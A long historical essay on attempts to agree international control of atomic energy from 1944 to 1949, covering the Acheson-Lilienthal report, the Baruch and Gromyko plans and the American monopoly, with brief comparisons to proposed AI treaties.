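Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the Anglo-American bomb project, feared an arms race before anyone had a bomb. He raised this concern with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July, he urged the Western Allies to discuss control with the Soviet Union early, while the three countries still had a common enemy and the bomb was only a prospect. The Western Allies could admit that the project existed without explaining how to build a bomb.

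Bohr argued that an offer should come before a weapon exists, when the leading country gives up little by making it and its rival has less reason to see it as a threat. Churchill rejected this. Roosevelt was friendlier in person, but in September the two men signed a secret note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, that rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

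Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, reached a similar view within weeks. In a memorandum of 30 September 1944 to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, they argued that the American and British lead would be short. They recommended publishing the scientific story as soon as the United States had demonstrated the bomb and withholding only the manufacturing and military details. An international office would then oversee the exchange of research, and its staff could enter laboratories and military plants in every country.

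Officials disagreed about how long the American lead would last. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, reports that Stimson's advisory committee heard two estimates in May 1945. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union would need three to four years to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought 20 years was much more likely, a figure Conant called "highly unsafe". Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry toward an agreement.

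On 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima and days before he left office, Secretary of War Henry Stimson sent President Truman a memorandum proposing that the United States consult the British and then approach the Soviet Union directly. Under his plan, the three governments would stop making and improving bombs, the United States would lock away those it had, and nobody would use one in war unless all three agreed. He expected the Soviets to ignore a proposal from a large group of nations, and he feared that negotiating with the bomb on display would deepen their suspicion. Whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less to him than whether they were willing partners by then.

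Stimson's offer was simple and quick, but it relied almost entirely on trust because it included no way to check whether a secret Soviet programme had stopped. Truman moved more slowly, telling Congress in October that he would first hold talks with Britain and Canada, the wartime partners in the project. On 15 November the three governments declared that they would share basic science with every nation but withhold industrial know-how until safeguards existed. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission to design those safeguards.

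### An agreement to negotiate

The Soviet Union joined in December, when James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, met the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. The three agreed to sponsor a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). Wu records that the Soviet side obtained a change making the Commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Soviet Union held a veto there, as did the United States, Britain, France and China, so it had made sure from the start that no control scheme could take effect through the Council against its will.

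The General Assembly created the UNAEC on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The resolution instructed them to propose ways to exchange basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect complying states through inspection and other safeguards. The work was to proceed in stages, with each building confidence before the next began. The resolution did not settle who would make concessions in the first stage, and the talks later stalled on that question.

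Congress limited Byrnes's room to bargain, despite the unanimous mood. Senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members obtained repeated assurances from Truman that the United States would release no atomic information before adequate safeguards existed. Attitudes in Congress hardened further early in 1946, when news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had passed on atomic information.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

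Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to decide what the United States should propose. Its members included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and met for more than seven weeks. By their own account, they began far apart and ended in complete agreement. Historians call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

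In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the obvious scheme, in which every country would develop atomic energy as it liked, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors to check that it kept its promise. They concluded unanimously that this scheme offered no prospect of security.

Part of the difficulty was technical, because peaceful and military programmes are nearly identical for much of their course. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and judge what the operators intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235, would need 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. Besides reading instruments, inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

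Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human problems of inspection. They doubted that able scientists would take a job auditing and looking for bad faith. They expected residents, Americans probably as much as anyone, to resent large numbers of privileged foreigners prying into mines and factories. They also expected governments to bribe or threaten inspectors, or be accused of it, and each incident to become a diplomatic quarrel. Such inspectors would also learn the kind of unrelated secrets that, in Coe and Vaynman's theory, lead states to refuse inspection.

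An agency that only inspected would also fall behind. Its staff would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of, and the people most likely to discover such a principle would be working for the governments under inspection. Finally, each state would suspect its neighbours of cheating and be tempted to start a secret programme as insurance, so inspection alone would encourage the violations it was supposed to prevent.

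### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments altogether. They could propose this because the work depended on one scarce material, uranium. It was the only substance found in nature in any quantity that could sustain a chain reaction, and it occurred in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. Thorium, another heavy metal, could also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The plan relied on uranium in the way that MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence relies on specialised chips. The consultants needed this dependence on a scarce material to last only a decade or two. Wu notes that prospectors soon found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

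A new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, and build and operate all the plants that separated uranium-235 or made plutonium. It would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, so that it would learn of new dangers first. Its staff would come from many countries. The consultants expected the agency to attract better people than a police force could, because it would be growing and would have real science to do.

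Nations and private firms would keep all other nuclear work. They could run small reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine and research. In time they could also run power stations, under licence from the Authority and on fuel leased from it. Much of the inspection would happen when the Authority's engineers visited to advise on a reactor. If the Authority suspected hidden work somewhere it had no right to enter, it might ask a body such as the International Court to request access.

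The private share depended on "denaturing", or mixing the fuel with material that made it useless for bombs but still good for power. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a skilled state could undo the process with complex facilities. They thought a government that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. They also calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel, so the Authority would own roughly half of all atomic power.

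Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued twelve days after the report itself, public questions about denaturing led Groves to call together leading Manhattan Project scientists to examine how much safety it offered. Wu adds that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice.

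### How a seizure would give warning

Under this plan, only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build a plutonium reactor, so inspectors could treat either act by anyone else as a violation without having to determine its purpose. Barnard and colleagues compared such an act to a "red light". They conceded that a state might hide one operation, but thought the whole chain from mine to bomb was too large to conceal.

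The consultants also had to consider that a government might openly send its army to seize the Authority's plants. A United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's forces. They therefore wanted the charter to spread mines, stockpiles and plants among nations so that no country had an advantage. If one government seized the facilities on its soil, the others would still have similar ones on theirs and could begin making bombs at about the same time. The seizure would also be a warning of war, early enough to be useful.

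In full operation, the plan would therefore have placed the means of making bombs in several countries, presumably including the Soviet Union. In the terms used for AI, this was deliberate diffusion under common management. The consultants defended it by pointing out that other nations then had no protection against Oak Ridge and Hanford except American good intentions or a secret programme of their own. They also believed the American monopoly could not last, because most observers accepted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

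The value of such a system depends on how much warning it gives. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UNAEC, estimated that a state starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. International plants would therefore have made violations easier to detect, but would also have shortened the time a violator needed to build a weapon.

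### The years in between

Once the scheme was running, the same rules would bind every country. The transition was harder, because only the United States would have bombs at the start.

Barnard and colleagues settled only that the Authority had to gain control of raw materials before anything else could work. They left the rest to negotiation, including the dates on which the United States would stop making bombs and hand over its plants. Acheson's committee noted in its letter sending the report to Byrnes that the plan did not require the United States to stop production when the talks opened, or even when the Authority began work.

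The United States would also share information in stages. During the talks it would reveal enough for others to judge the proposals. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was established, the engineering know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the knowledge of how to build a bomb last. The committee estimated that the opening disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year on a five-year programme.

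The consultants assured their readers that if the plan collapsed along the way, the United States would at every point be in a "favorable position", because at least some of the plants would still be on its territory. Senators needed that assurance, but the State Department had put the report on public sale for 20 cents, so a Soviet reader could also learn from it that the United States would carry less of the risk for some years. This was the commitment problem again, made worse because the United States, as the stronger party, would also decide whether the conditions for its own disarmament had been met.

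### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents of both parties, on 18 March 1946, largely because his name carried more weight in the Senate than a scientist's. Baruch assured senators in writing that there would be no disclosure without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. He resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal report because he thought it would reduce him to a "messenger boy". Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to work under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. His delegation consisted largely of bankers and included a mining engineer, Fred Searls.

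Some of Baruch's changes came from that background. Searls doubted that an international body could manage every source of uranium, and a mining executive warned Baruch of upset wages and dissatisfied workers. John Hancock, another member of the delegation, argued that a country that obtained uranium as a by-product of more valuable mining would never give up ownership, and he preferred to rely on more inspection. Acheson replied that the Soviets would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not settle the point. The plan Baruch presented would bring deposits under the Authority's "dominion", a term broad enough to include national mines under supervision.

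In his speech opening the UNAEC's first session on 14 June, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (full text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the Authority, its control of dangerous plants, its monopoly on explosives research and its wide distribution of facilities. He played down denaturing, which he thought the public had overestimated, and insisted that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country.

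Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. Barnard and colleagues had concentrated on warning other states in time for them to act. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance, as immediate and certain as possible, for illegally holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing or interfering with the Authority's property, or running dangerous projects without its licence. He suggested that individuals might also be liable, as in the Nuremberg trials then under way.

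The United Nations Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block punishment, so Baruch called for ending the veto in this one field. He said "there must be no veto" to protect states that broke their promise not to develop or use atomic weapons. Without it, a majority of the Council, where the United States could usually count on more votes, could lawfully have ordered action against the Soviet Union. Carrying out that order would still have meant a war between great powers.

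Baruch also settled the order of steps, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full know-how only after governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. All of this remained subject to American constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a say. In the same speech he said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed guarantees against germ and gas weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. He did not make that a formal condition, but it gave a suspicious listener reason to wonder when the Americans would consider the system adequate.

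### The Gromyko Plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of concluding it. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators. The UNAEC would form one committee to arrange the exchange of scientific information and another to study how to make states comply, including through sanctions. Gromyko said almost nothing about the American proposal directly, except that the veto must stay.

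Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee's judgement that this was "no plan at all" but a few principles that deliberately left the form of control vague. That is a fair description of its contents, though it was clear as a bargaining position. Baruch had already argued against its main idea, saying that nations had tried simple renunciation before and failed.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (19 June 1946) |
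|---|---|---|---|
| **American bombs** | The United States stops making them at a date left to negotiation; they go in the end | It stops production and disposes of them once control works and penalties exist | Destroyed within three months of the convention |
| **American secrets** | Released in stages, bomb design last | Some during the talks, more after ratification, the full know-how at the end | A committee recommends how to exchange scientific information |
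| **Dangerous American plants** | Pass to the Authority after it controls raw materials | Pass to the Authority in stages | Remain American |
| **Uranium and thorium everywhere, Soviet deposits included** | Pass to the Authority first, by ownership or lease | Come early under the Authority's "dominion", in forms that vary by deposit | Remain national |
| **Other states' right to build dangerous plants** | Ends as the Authority takes over each activity | Ends in the same way, with penalties | Remains; only weapons are illegal |
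| **Entry for foreign officials** | Geological surveys from the start, limited inspection later | Free access for the Authority's staff | Left to a later committee |
| **Veto over punishment** | Other states respond alone or together | The five permanent members give it up | The five permanent members keep it |

In each government's plan, the earliest heavy sacrifice fell on the other side. Baruch's plan would have brought foreign surveyors into the Soviet Union and put its uranium under outside control while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed how to verify Soviet promises. The American concession would also have been easier to reverse. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have kept its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have built new bombs, but under Baruch's, the Soviet Union could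 not have taken back what the foreign surveyors had learned.

### Bikini, Congress and the public

American nuclear tests that summer made it harder for Baruch to persuade anyone that the United States meant to give up the bomb. On 1 July, 17 days after his speech, the American armed forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July they exploded another under water. Military planners wanted to know what the weapon did to ships, but the tests also meant that the United States was visibly learning how to fight with a weapon it was offering to abolish.

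On 26 July 1946, Congress approved the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act gave control of the American programme to a civilian commission, which Wu thinks may have kept foreign governments from seeing the programme as mainly a way to make weapons. The Act also created a category of secret "restricted data" and banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain lost its claim to American help, although it had joined its bomb project to the American one and had wartime promises of continued collaboration.

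The Act did not legally block the Baruch Plan, because one section provided that an international arrangement approved by the Senate or Congress would override any conflicting part of the law. Wu thinks the secrecy provisions may still have made other countries doubt American promises to give up the monopoly. The provisions did show that although Baruch could offer disclosure in stages, Congress would judge whether each stage had arrived.

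In less than a year, the bomb had also become harder to give up, a process known in this debate as entrenchment. By April 1946 the army had discharged nearly seven million people, partly because many Americans thought the new weapon made a large army unnecessary. One historian Wu cites argues that as conventional forces shrank and distrust of the Soviet Union grew, the bomb became more central to American defence and more worth protecting.

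Baruch told the UNAEC that public opinion supported "a world movement toward security". But a 1948 State Department account, quoted by Wu, found that support for international control fell whenever a question also mentioned "bomb secrets", because people wanted to keep them. This does not establish how many Americans favoured control, but it suggests that their support was weakest on disclosure, which every version of the plan required. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly conclude from the period that the public can be an important force for cooperation but is poorly informed and open to manipulation.

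### From July to the December vote

The UNAEC divided its work among committees, and the American delegation submitted three memoranda in July that spelled out its proposals. At a committee meeting that month, Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept them "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection was incompatible with the sovereignty of states, that its importance was much exaggerated, and that the only real method of control was cooperation among the United Nations.

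Acheson had predicted that the Soviets would refuse to rely on inspection, which was one reason to prefer international ownership. Moscow objected to both, because foreigners would run part of the Soviet economy under international ownership and move freely through it under inspection. Baruch answered in October that every treaty limits sovereignty, and that the freedom to accept such limits is part of sovereignty. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it could not reassure a government that treated even ordinary facts about its industry as state secrets.

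When the political talks stalled, the delegates turned to their Scientific and Technical Committee. It reported at the start of October that it found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was technically impossible. The committee had deliberately left political feasibility out of account, and it had no remit to say which government should go first. Most of its information came from American publications, and the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the underlying facts were limited and incomplete. Even so, this was the only important finding that the experts on both sides let stand.

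Another committee then worked through the safeguards needed at each stage of production. The result borrowed heavily from the American proposals but was less strict about ownership than the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The agency would not need to own mines or ore still in the ground, and it could combine accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing as each activity required.

The UNAEC sent its first report to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Moscow said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and it was also unwilling to give up its veto. The same account describes the six months after Baruch's speech as a debate in name only, in which neither side changed its position. Soviet documents show that the refusal was deliberate.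 According to University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they show that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to their country's position at the United Nations, even though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote. He had won ten of twelve votes for the American approach, but the Soviet Union, the one other state likely to build a bomb soon, abstained, which made the majority almost worthless. The Security Council failed to agree on the report and sent the question back to the UNAEC in March 1947. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the majority rejected twelve amendments proposed by the Soviet Union. The UNAEC's second report, in September, was more detailed but changed no one's position. In its third report,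 in May 1948, the UNAEC admitted an impasse. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, without consequence for the Soviet Union. It suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

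## Whether nuclear control could have been agreed before 1949

The United Nations talks on atomic energy failed on the terms that Baruch and Gromyko offered in 1946, but other terms or an earlier start might have done better. Each of the three windows claimed for AI has a counterpart in this period. Bohr wanted to approach Moscow before anyone had a bomb. Hiroshima then frightened governments and the public. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted just over four years. Although the fear and the monopoly began within weeks of each other, they were separate windows, because fear could make people want an agreement and the monopoly gave Washington something to trade for one.

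### Before the bomb was shown

An early approach to Moscow would have given away less than American officials thought. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, Truman and Byrnes believed in July 1945 that Stalin knew nothing about their work on the bomb. But Soviet intelligence had long since obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists told their government that a bomb was feasible. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the spy who passed it on was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies. In September 1942 the Soviet State Defense Committee, in *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, told the Academy of Sciences to resume its research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible.

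Admitting that the American project existed would therefore have told Stalin little and might have removed a grievance, since he knew his allies were hiding it from him. He also had less to give up then. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book, notes that Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to begin a full-scale programme, despite his spies' warnings. Holloway also asks whether Stalin would have bargained less hard over Europe's borders if the Americans had kept him better informed.

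But nobody with the authority to offer the Soviet Union an agreement wanted to do so. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, finds that Roosevelt aimed the project's secrecy at the Soviet Union as well as Germany from the start. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush, one of Roosevelt's scientific advisers, complained that the president had negotiated postwar atomic relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the question, and had thought it "only part way through". On 31 May 1945 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested inviting the Soviet Union to watch the tests. According to Consortium News' *Atomic Bombings at 75* (2020), most of those at the meeting disagreed, including Byrnes, who feared that the Soviets would become partners and the United States would lose its lead.

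Stimson later argued for a direct approach to the Soviet Union, but in December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to share nothing without a real concession in return, such as freer government there. In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam, he was still asking how to use the American head start, and the Soviet wish to take part, to bring about such changes. Zaidi and Dafoe think this shows he completely misunderstood what the Soviet leaders wanted.

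Moscow also showed little sign of seeking a bargain. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) describes how Soviet intelligence approached Bohr in 1945 for technical information, and how Beria, the secret police chief, sent Stalin the report of the meeting. Because the Soviet government could steal atomic secrets, it had less reason to make concessions for them.

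This period is also a poor test of the veil of uncertainty. The United States was building vast factories while the Soviet Union had a small research effort, so both governments could guess who would finish first. Bohr was asking the likely winner to be generous, which is harder than asking two equal rivals to insure each other against losing. The United States and Britain would have given up little by trying his approach. But no one has found terms that both the American and Soviet governments would have accepted in 1944, and because Roosevelt and Churchill refused to ask the Soviets, the historical record doesn't show whether such terms existed.

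### After Hiroshima

In the United States, the shock of Hiroshima had much the effect that advocates of AI treaties hope a warning shot would have. Four months after the bombing, Secretary of State James Byrnes took to Moscow a State Department plan based on a proposal by Vannevar Bush. In the plan's final stage, the United States would have converted its bombs to peaceful uses. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this shift toward international control to fear of atomic war, a feeling after years of fighting that ordinary politics had failed, enthusiasm for new international bodies such as the United Nations, and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control.

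Americans wanted to be rid of the danger from the bomb but had not accepted the measures that would require. In September 1945, polls found that about 70% opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to build one soon. In October, 67% wanted the leading countries to agree never to use the bomb in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council.

Stalin reacted differently. On 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, he told Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, that Soviet scientists had tried to solve the problem and failed. According to the American record in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, he agreed that peaceful use of the discovery would mean the end of war and aggressors, but said the secret would have to be well kept. Twelve days later he signed an order setting up a Special Committee under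 Beria to build an atomic bomb. The order gave Beria control of all foreign spying on the subject and told the committee to search for uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). Soviet institutions could not ask about the work without special permission, which suggests that Stalin would have opposed foreign inspections.

Gregg Herken, a historian of American atomic policy quoted by Pruitt in a History.com article, says that Stalin went straight to his subordinates and demanded faster work from Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge. In public and with allies, Stalin played down the weapon. In November 1945 he told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. A Wilson Center article on Hokkaido accepts that he may have been bluffing, but argues that even if he was frightened, he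 was unlikely to show it by making concessions.

According to Holloway in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Stalin saw the bombing as directed partly against the Soviet Union, since he thought Japan was already close to defeat. He believed the Americans would take any concession as proof that the bomb gave them leverage and would then ask for more, so he became harder to deal with. Americans imagined the same thing happening to their own cities, while Stalin saw a weapon that only his rival had. In terms of the bargaining models, Hiroshima raised the value of winning for both sides but raised the perceived danger of the race mainly for the Americans.

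### The bomb at the London meeting

American diplomacy soon gave Stalin's interpretation some support. In September 1945 the foreign ministers of the leading Allies met in London for their first postwar conference. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviets more amenable without his having to mention it. According to an official history on the US Department of Energy's OSTI website, Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket".

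In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson had warned against negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", and the London conference bore him out. On 28 September, in *Molotov telegram to Stalin*, Molotov (1945) agreed with Stalin that it was better to let the conference fail than to make significant concessions to Byrnes, and proposed demanding that the United States recognise the governments in Romania and Bulgaria. The ministers were quarrelling over the postwar settlement, so the conference might have failed without the bomb. But the bomb gained Byrnes nothing, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that realising this helped persuade him to adopt the cooperative plan he took to Moscow in December.

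While Byrnes was away, Stimson asked Truman to make the Soviets a direct offer. According to October minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Byrnes had "begged" Stimson before leaving not to recommend discussing the question with other countries, and he said that he agreed most closely with Groves. The cabinet considered Stimson's proposal on 21 September, and some members wrongly thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. But the Office of the Historian's *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* reproduces a memorandum, written after that meeting, that endorsed his approach and the idea of a mutual halt to bomb work.

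This was probably the best chance for an agreement. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Omnilogy, 2020), a reposted essay, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's advice. The proposed halt would have applied to both countries, and the Soviet programme was only weeks into its expansion. But Stalin had ordered that expansion three weeks before Stimson wrote to Truman, and had put a secret police chief in charge. He could have accepted a halt and kept building, since Stimson's plan included no way to detect violations. The essay gives reason to think the talks would have started better, but it does not show that Stalin would have stopped.

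Truman's statement of 8 October, that the United States would not tell other countries how to manufacture the bomb, can only have encouraged Stalin to continue. Soviet officials could read about it in a digest by TASS, the state news agency. Another Soviet digest from that month, in the Digital Archive, reported that some American senators opposed revealing the secret.

### How long Washington thought it had

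The American nuclear monopoly's value in bargaining depended on how long it would last. Bush and Conant's estimate of three to four years proved almost exactly right, but Groves's estimate of 20 years prevailed. In early 1946 Truman believed the monopoly would last a long time, a view he got directly from Groves.

Groves did not disclose that his forecast assumed the Soviet Union would struggle to get usable uranium. He was trying to corner the world's supply through an Anglo-American body called the Combined Development Trust. In September 1944 he predicted that it could control 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97% of uranium output and 65% of the thorium supply. He thought the poorer Soviet ores would need a revolution in extraction methods. Because the buying campaign was secret, outsiders could not examine his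 assumption. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find good ore, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly.

The flaw was that a share of known output is a poor guide to what a determined state may find if it looks. Stalin's order of August 1945 had already put prospectors to work in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. Groves also underrated Soviet industry. In 1948 he compared it to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, points out that Soviet national output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet Union could afford to copy it. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one.

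A government that expects to keep a weapon to itself for 20 years gives up far more by signing a treaty than one that expects to keep it for four. Stalin thought that he could catch up with the Americans or make up the difference with conventional forces. The two governments therefore disagreed about what the American bomb was worth, and the concessions that Washington thought fair to ask in return for giving it up seemed excessive to Moscow. This is the overconfidence problem from bargaining theory, except that the disagreement was about how long a lead would last instead of the odds of victory.

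The long estimate also shaped the offer, because Washington felt little pressure to arrange the steps so that Moscow gained something early. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a worse one because they believed the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. Officials also had reason to be guarded in the talks, since a frank discussion of raw materials might have revealed the uranium campaign. Many policymakers were so confident of a long monopoly that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests, and a war plan of the period assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

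The United States also had far fewer bombs during its monopoly than almost anyone knew. In January 1946 American planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the real number in 1947.

### Bargaining from the monopoly

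By the time the delegations were negotiating, neither government expected much from the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, once Soviet conduct, especially towards Turkey, had convinced him that concessions would not work. His administration continued the talks largely for propaganda and wanted the Soviet Union to be blamed when they failed. Stalin's government also hoped to embarrass the United States and learn what it could about the American programme.

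Congress made it harder for Truman to offer the Soviets more. Late in 1945 Byrnes had kept sceptical members out of his atomic diplomacy, and they undermined it. Groves may have leaked the news of the Canadian spy ring, which turned the public further against sharing atomic information. Truman appointed Baruch to reassure the Senate, and soon regretted it. A president less constrained by Congress could have offered the Soviets better terms, but a treaty that the Senate rejected would not have helped them.

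The Soviet Union moved slightly toward accepting verification in the autumn of 1946. Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's personal files. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, told Molotov and Beria that their position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November Molotov proposed calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this two days later. These bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

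Holloway doubts that this exchange was a missed chance, although the Soviet Union had accepted inspection in principle. Stalin had good reason to offer a coherent alternative even if he did not want an agreement, because the offer denied the United States any political gain from its monopoly. The Americans never tested the offer by asking what the inspectors could visit. In 1948 Soviet delegates still had instructions to treat a proposed quota system for atomic production as useless unless it came with a ban on atomic weapons.

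Soviet leaders also had a practical reason to fear inspectors. American planners struggled to choose atomic targets in the Soviet Union because they did not know where its facilities were, and a team surveying its mines and plants would have revealed the locations. Several American generals favoured a preventive strike, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic sites bombed. Skobeltsyn expected that any controlling body would "probably" be American in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have told Washington enough without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

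A monopoly also makes arms control harder because the country that is behind has little to offer in return. Until 1949, a halt to testing or a limit on stockpiles would have bound only the United States. The Soviet Union could offer only to give up its programme and reveal its resources, and both promises required the inspection it feared most.

Washington lost its chance to agree on nuclear control well before its monopoly ended. OSTI calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947, about two and a half years before the first Soviet test. In mid-1947 Oppenheimer, the main designer of the original plan, asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. Distrust had made the American arsenal seem more necessary while the Soviet programme accelerated. The spread of nuclear weapons cannot explain the failure, because no other country yet had a bomb.

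### What could have changed the result

Historians agree on much of this but differ over how much the United States could have achieved with better choices. Herken, whose book *The Winning Weapon* Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most reliable account, emphasises American errors, above all the belief that an "atomic secret" could preserve the monopoly. Bernstein is less inclined to blame one government, and concluded in a 1974 article, *The Quest for Security*, that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ready to take the risks the other required. Holloway's Soviet evidence makes a more flexible American offer look less promising, because Stalin had committed himself to a bomb before the negotiations began. Zaidi and Dafoe go furthest and judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it.

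Their verdict is convincing for full international control but less so about timing. Stalin committed to a full-scale programme partly in response to Hiroshima, so an approach in 1944 would have come before one of the main obstacles existed. Gromyko, looking back forty years later, was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If each leader refused partly because he expected the other to refuse, an early exchange of assurances might have mattered, though it would not have solved the problem of inspecting a closed country.

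The most concrete Soviet complaint, made in *Pravda*, was that the United States would continue making bombs through most of the transition. A different order of steps would have answered it. The plan that Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete, so American production could, for example, have stopped on the day foreign surveyors entered the Soviet Union. This would have been a substantial concession because the United States had only a few bombs in stock, but its military would have objected for the same reason. Stalin would also still have believed that the surveyors were looking for targets.

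The United States could easily have dropped Baruch's demand about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all saw that the veto hardly mattered, because the other signatories could act against a violator without the Security Council's agreement. The demand gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse, but Baruch had praised it so highly in public that he could not retreat. Without the demand, the Soviet delegation would have had to argue more openly about inspection.

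A more accurate estimate of the Soviet programme might have made Truman hurry to reach an agreement, but it could also have made war more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe list a more alarming assessment of Soviet progress, and better intelligence on where the facilities were, among the conditions that would have made a preventive strike a realistic option. A state that learns it is about to lose its lead can become more willing to attack its rival's laboratories as well as more interested in a treaty.

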